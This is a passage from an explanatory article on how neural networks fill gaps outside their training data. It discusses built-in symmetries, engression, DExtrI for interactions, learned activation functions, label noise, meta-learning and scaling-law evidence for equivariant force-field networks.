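The answerable bands contained 56.3% of the queries. A formula-search program recovered sin(x² + y²) from the raw coordinates, and its error on these queries was about 10⁻¹⁶. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the same queries and 4.21 on the rest. In both cases, the disagreement among the networks was only about a quarter as large as the error.

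Distance from the training data usually ranked the queries in the wrong order. Answerable queries were on average 1.16 units from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for unanswerable ones, because the band next to the training data is unanswerable. When one query of each kind was chosen at random, the answerable one was farther away about 69% of the time and had higher ensemble disagreement about 67% of the time.

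This result comes from one preprint with a constructed target, and the backwards ranking depends on where the bands fall. It also measures whether the sine rule determines the answer to a query, not whether the ensemble answers correctly. The ensemble was badly wrong in every band, so a distance check would have been right to reject all these queries. Checking for outputs outside the range seen in training would also have easily caught errors above 4, since a sine stays between −1 and 1.

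The answers follow from the data only if we assume that the function repeats. The training data cover 0.61 of a period, so they contain no repetition. The assumption came from including sine in the search program's list of allowed operations. When the researchers removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula without warning, and that formula beat the next-best one by more than twice the margin they required. The only sign of trouble was a poor fit to the training data. That sign would be absent if a wrong formula fit the training data as well as the right one and differed from it only farther out.

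The general claim is close to true by definition if "generalises" means exact agreement at any distance, but it has simple counterexamples if the word means a small error. For example, the ReLU network trained on x² between 0 and 2 does not compute a square, yet at x = 2.1, outside the support, it predicts 4.4 where the true value is 4.41, an error of 0.2%. Rocha and colleagues concede that their criterion is not a theorem, and that a network whose output levels off outside the support can stay close to a target that also levels off there without having learned anything about that region. They would count the criterion as refuted only if a network agreed exactly with the target on test inputs chosen to expose errors, a standard that a useful approximation would fail.

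For many tasks, such as naming the objects in a photograph, nobody can write an exact rule for a model to execute. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison of two kinds of model on abstract visual puzzles. Models that wrote programs did better at precise calculations and combinations of concepts, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on fuzzier perceptual concepts.

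## What makes a network fill a gap correctly?

A network that has no exact rule to execute fills a gap correctly only if its inductive bias favours a function close to the true one there. Engineers can build such a bias into the network, let the network learn it from other data, or add training examples from inside the gap.

| Approach | What determines the answer in the gap | Main cost | When it fails |
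|---|---|---|---|
| Build structure in | An assumption about the problem | Extra computation, and more harm from wrong labels | The assumption is false |
| Learn the bias from other data | What related tasks have in common | Many related tasks and a lot of training | The new task is unlike them |
| Put data in the gap | The new examples, together with the existing bias | Finding and labelling the examples | The examples are too few, or the gap extends far beyond them |

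### Building in a symmetry

Suppose a network has to predict the force that one atom exerts on another, given the arrow x between them. In every training example the arrow points east, and one example has x = (2, 0) and a force of (3, 0). These data don't determine the force for an arrow that points north. But physics has no preferred direction, so if we rotate the pair of atoms, the force rotates with it. Mathematicians call such a function equivariant under rotation, which means that

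f(Rx) = R f(x)

for every rotation R. A quarter turn takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), so an equivariant network that fits the example has to predict (0, 3) there.

A simple way to build this in is to have the network learn only a number s that depends on the arrow's length, then multiply the arrow by it: f(x) = s(|x|)·x. The example fixes s(2) at 1.5, which determines the force at distance 2 in every direction but doesn't constrain s(5). The symmetry therefore fills gaps in direction but not in distance, just as the ensemble with distance built in did well at new angles and badly at new distances.

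A network can't learn the right answer if it has a built-in symmetry that the task doesn't have. For example, a digit classifier whose output never changes under rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, however many examples it gets. Even a correct symmetry usually takes extra memory or computation to build in, according to *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023).

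### Assuming where the noise enters

Regression models usually add noise to the output, as in Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, add it to the input instead, so that Y = g(X + η), and assume that g always rises or always falls. The outputs then contain information about g outside the range of the training inputs.

To see how, suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs cover 1 to 2, and the noise takes values evenly between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, we can reason as follows:

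- The noise has median zero, so the median output at each training input x is g(x).
- At x = 1, a quarter of the outputs exceed 2.25. This is also the median output at x = 1.5, so a quarter of the noise values exceed 0.5.
- At x = 2, a quarter of the outputs exceed 6.25. Since a quarter of the noise values exceed 0.5, g(2.5) must be 6.25.

No training input is above 2, but adding noise gives g arguments as high as 3. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise never exceeds η_max, their method recovers g exactly up to η_max beyond the last training input. More noise therefore allows more extrapolation, and with unbounded noise the method recovers g everywhere. The proof assumes infinite data, symmetric noise that doesn't depend on the input, and a training range that extends indefinitely in the other direction. In the example, the result determines the median output up to x = 3. The average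 output is harder to determine because, even just past x = 2, it depends partly on g at arguments above 3.

Least squares would throw this information away, because it fits only the average output. Engression trains a network that takes random noise as an extra input and so produces random outputs. If Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent outputs for the same x, the loss is the average of

|Y − Ŷ| − ½|Ŷ − Ŷ′|.

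The first term of the loss favours outputs close to the data, and the second favours outputs that differ from each other. The loss is lowest when the network's outputs have the same distribution as the real ones.

We can partly check the assumption within the range of the training data. Noise inside a function spreads the outputs more where the function is steeper, and in the example the middle half of the outputs spans 2 units at x = 1 and 4 units at x = 2. But ordinary output noise that grows with x could produce the same pattern. Shen and Meinshausen also show that when the assumption is false, for a quadratic target with only two training inputs, the method tends towards a straight line, which is wrong but predictable.

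In a test on air pollution data, networks learned from the lowest quarter of readings for one pollutant, then predicted a second pollutant from higher readings of the first. Networks trained with least squares gave very different predictions from run to run, especially the deeper ones. Networks with the same architectures trained with engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, then became moderately inaccurate.

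### From single factors to combinations

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) applies the idea to missing combinations. The training data vary one input at a time, such as the dose of a single drug, while the test inputs vary several at once.

Suppose Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε is standard normal noise, and the training data include no cases where both inputs are raised. The median output is 1 when both inputs are zero and 2.72 when either one is raised to 1. The data also include cases where only x₁ is raised to 1 and the noise happens to be 1, and there the output is 7.39. If we assume that x₂ and the noise enter the same sum, raising x₂ by 1 must have the same effect as raising the noise by 1, so the median when both inputs are 1 is also 7.39. Adding the separate effects of the two inputs would instead give 4.44.

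Their method, DExtrI, fits models of the form

Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε)),

where the first sum holds the separate effects and the second the interactions. They prove that if two models in the allowed class agree on the full distribution of outputs for all single-input data, they agree on every combination of values within the training ranges. The allowed class is narrow:

- The interaction functions gₖ must be built from exponentials and polynomials, but can't be polynomials alone.
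- All the functions must be analytic.
- The noise must be unbounded, and the sum of the interactions must increase with it.
- Each interaction must involve a different set of inputs, and the noise must grow at a different rate in each.

The neural networks in the experiments do not enforce all of these conditions, and there is no result yet on how much data the method needs. The table gives squared errors, relative to the variance of the training outputs, for two collections of drug tests and two tasks of predicting how training settings affect a network's error.

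| Test on new combinations | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, O'Neil | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| Drugs, ALMANAC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Training settings, kc1 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.96 | 2.98 |
| Training settings, blood_transfusion | 3.38 | 3.12 | 1.83 | 2.65 |

DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight training-settings tasks, each with only 39 training observations, though its lead on one was just 0.002. It did worse than every other method, including a linear model, on the eighth task, blood_transfusion. Its error on the O'Neil drugs was the lowest of any method but still about as large as the variance of the training outputs, so these results are improvements on poor predictions.

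### Matching simplicity to the task

An engineer can also change how strongly a network favours simple functions by changing its activation function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searched for the activation function that best suited each task. The search defined each candidate by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with those values fixed, and an outer loop adjusted them to lower the loss on held-out examples. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the activation function it found would work in later training runs.

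Searching for a better activation function gained almost nothing for classifying small images. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, an already popular smooth variant. But when the same networks had to predict the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, ReLU networks were much less accurate, and learned activation functions clearly improved them by allowing more complex functions. The images were the same in both tasks, so the best bias depended on the form of the output.

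ReLU networks also did worse on average than decision trees across 16 real-world tabular datasets. In such data, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learning the activation functions eliminated this difference in performance. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, so a uniform increase in complexity would not have worked. On modular addition, networks with learned activation functions resembling sine waves reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

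In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and both always indicated the right class during training. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for photographs made the networks rely on them more, but with long enough training they again came to rely mainly on the digit. Finding that function required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class. These images come from inside the gap, so the improved bias depended on data missing from the original training set.

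### Strong biases and wrong labels

A strong bias helps most when the training labels are correct. In *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* ("interpolation" means fitting the training data exactly), Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when some labels are wrong. They trained convolutional networks to tell small circles from small crosses. The shapes were at most five pixels wide, so a five-by-five filter gave the strongest bias that still suited the task.

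With correct labels, networks with the smallest filters had the lowest test error. With 20% of the labels flipped, large-filter networks performed equally well whether training stopped at the best moment or continued to an exact fit, but continuing to an exact fit clearly hurt the performance of small-filter networks. The best large-filter networks fitted every wrong label, while the best small-filter networks fitted none.

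Building rotation into a network can make it more harmful to fit wrong labels. If a satellite photograph of a forest is labeled "river", a flexible network can fit the mistake with a change that affects few other images. A network that must give the same answer however an image is rotated will repeat the mistake on every rotated copy. Aerni and colleagues tested rotation by adding rotated copies of satellite images to the training set. Adding one copy of each image, turned by 180 degrees, was enough to make an exact fit to noisy labels harmful.

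They also prove a version for kernel regression in which the filter size grows as d^β, where d is the number of inputs. Above a threshold value of β, an exact fit has the same error rate as the best penalised fit, and the best fit has to include some of the noise. Below the threshold, where the bias is stronger, an exact fit has a worse error rate. All these results concern test data from the training distribution, so they describe sampling gaps. The practical advice is to keep the strong bias but stop training early or add a penalty.

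### Learning the bias from other tasks

Designers don't have to specify a bias themselves if they have many related tasks. In the two-weight model, the starting weights partly determined the output in the gap. Meta-learning chooses the starting weights on purpose. The version that Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* learns starting weights θ and a step size α for each weight. For each task it takes one training step,

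θ′ = θ − α·∇L(θ),

and measures the loss of θ′ on other examples from the same task. It then adjusts θ and α to lower this loss on average over many tasks.

Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models to test whether meta-training could replace architecture as the source of inductive bias. One task was to recognise 20 handwritten characters, from alphabets new to the network, given five examples of each. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

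| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With random initialization, the Transformer was about 62 percentage points behind the convolutional network. Meta-training cut this gap to about five points. The gap widened again when the meta-training alphabets were less like the test alphabets, and the performance of the convolutional network, with its built-in locality and weight sharing, dropped the least. The LSTM stayed far behind throughout. On the simpler task of learning rules about coloured shapes, meta-training nearly removed the differences between architectures.

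The tasks used for meta-training also cover a limited range, so learning a bias from them can move the extrapolation problem from inputs to tasks. In another experiment, each task was to learn from noisy examples how to compute the remainder after division by a particular number. After meta-training on odd divisors up to 40, the networks did somewhat worse on even divisors in the same range, but still far better than networks with random starting weights. After meta-training on divisors up to 20, every architecture failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40.

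Pretraining supplies a bias in a similar way, though nobody chooses the starting weights for how well they adapt.

### Examples that separate rival rules

In the images that join a digit to a photograph, "use the digit" and "use the photograph" give the same answers whenever the two parts match, so matching images don't favour either rule, however many there are. An image that pairs a digit with a photograph from a different class does favour one, because the two rules give different answers and only one can agree with the label.

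Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner sees one such image, and each rule gives a probability of 0.91 to the class it picks and 0.01 to each of the other nine. If the label follows the photograph, the photograph rule gave that label 91 times the probability that the digit rule did, so the odds shift toward the photograph rule by a factor of 91. Four such images shift the odds by a factor of about 69 million, which outweighs an initial preference of a million to one for the digit rule. An ordinary image doesn't change the odds, because both rules give its label the same probability.

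A trained network may need more than four separating examples, because it can keep the digit rule and memorise the exceptions. Four exceptions among 50,000 images barely affect the average loss, even before the network memorises them. This may be why the share of separating examples matters, as it did for the CoinRun agent.

Someone who knows a symmetry can produce such examples without collecting more data, by rotating each molecule in the training set along with its forces. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that on small datasets, after thousands of passes through the data, an ordinary Transformer trained with this augmentation needed no more data than an equivariant one, which has the symmetry built in. But the ordinary Transformer learns the symmetry only approximately, and only from the inputs it gets. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found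 that image models followed learned symmetries less closely on test images than on training images, and less closely still on out-of-distribution images.

### Does scale make architecture unimportant?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computation tend to outperform methods with built-in human knowledge in the long run. If he is right, a large network trained on varied data should learn a symmetry without having it built in. The image results partly support him, since larger models, larger datasets and modern training methods increased learned symmetry much more than one architectural change designed to increase it.

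Recent work on atoms also supports this view. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks with no built-in rotational symmetry, trained on large datasets, matched the best equivariant ones in accuracy and speed. On every dataset and target in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026), larger networks made smaller prediction errors and broke the symmetry less.

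The evidence for architecture comes from comparing networks trained with equal compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. For each kind, the loss fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the compute and γ is that kind's exponent. The last column of the table is calculated from these exponents.

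| Built-in structure | Exponent γ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| More detailed geometric features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

Halving the loss takes about 130 times the compute in the first row and less than six times in the last. If these trends continue, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. The equivariant networks need more operations per atom, but the comparison counts those operations, and the order was the same when the researchers measured training time instead. Adding a penalty for symmetry violations to the unconstrained network's loss used six times the compute and didn't change its exponent. Augmentation didn't bring that network level with the equivariant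 ones either.

The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did find a better exponent when they made the rotating features more detailed within a single architecture. But their unconstrained network was a basic design, and each model had to fit on one graphics processor. The 2024 comparison also favoured the equivariant Transformer at equal compute, and its advantage was larger on smaller datasets. Other unconstrained networks succeeded in 2026, which suggests that the slope of 0.142 is not a limit for all of them. Building in a correct symmetry currently seems worthwhile when compute or data are scarce, but the evidence at the largest scales is mixed.

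None of this shows that scale can replace inductive bias in a support gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested on held-out molecules from the same collection as the training data, where unfamiliar orientations are mostly sampling gaps that more data will shrink. A larger dataset closes a support gap only if it comes from a wider source.

Networks with matching test scores can also behave differently in use. Real atomic forces are conservative, meaning that moving an atom around a closed loop takes no net energy. A network can guarantee this by predicting an energy and deriving the forces from it. Predicting the forces directly is faster but does not guarantee it. The 2026 work on interatomic potentials found that direct-force networks with equal or better test accuracy often did worse in later applications.
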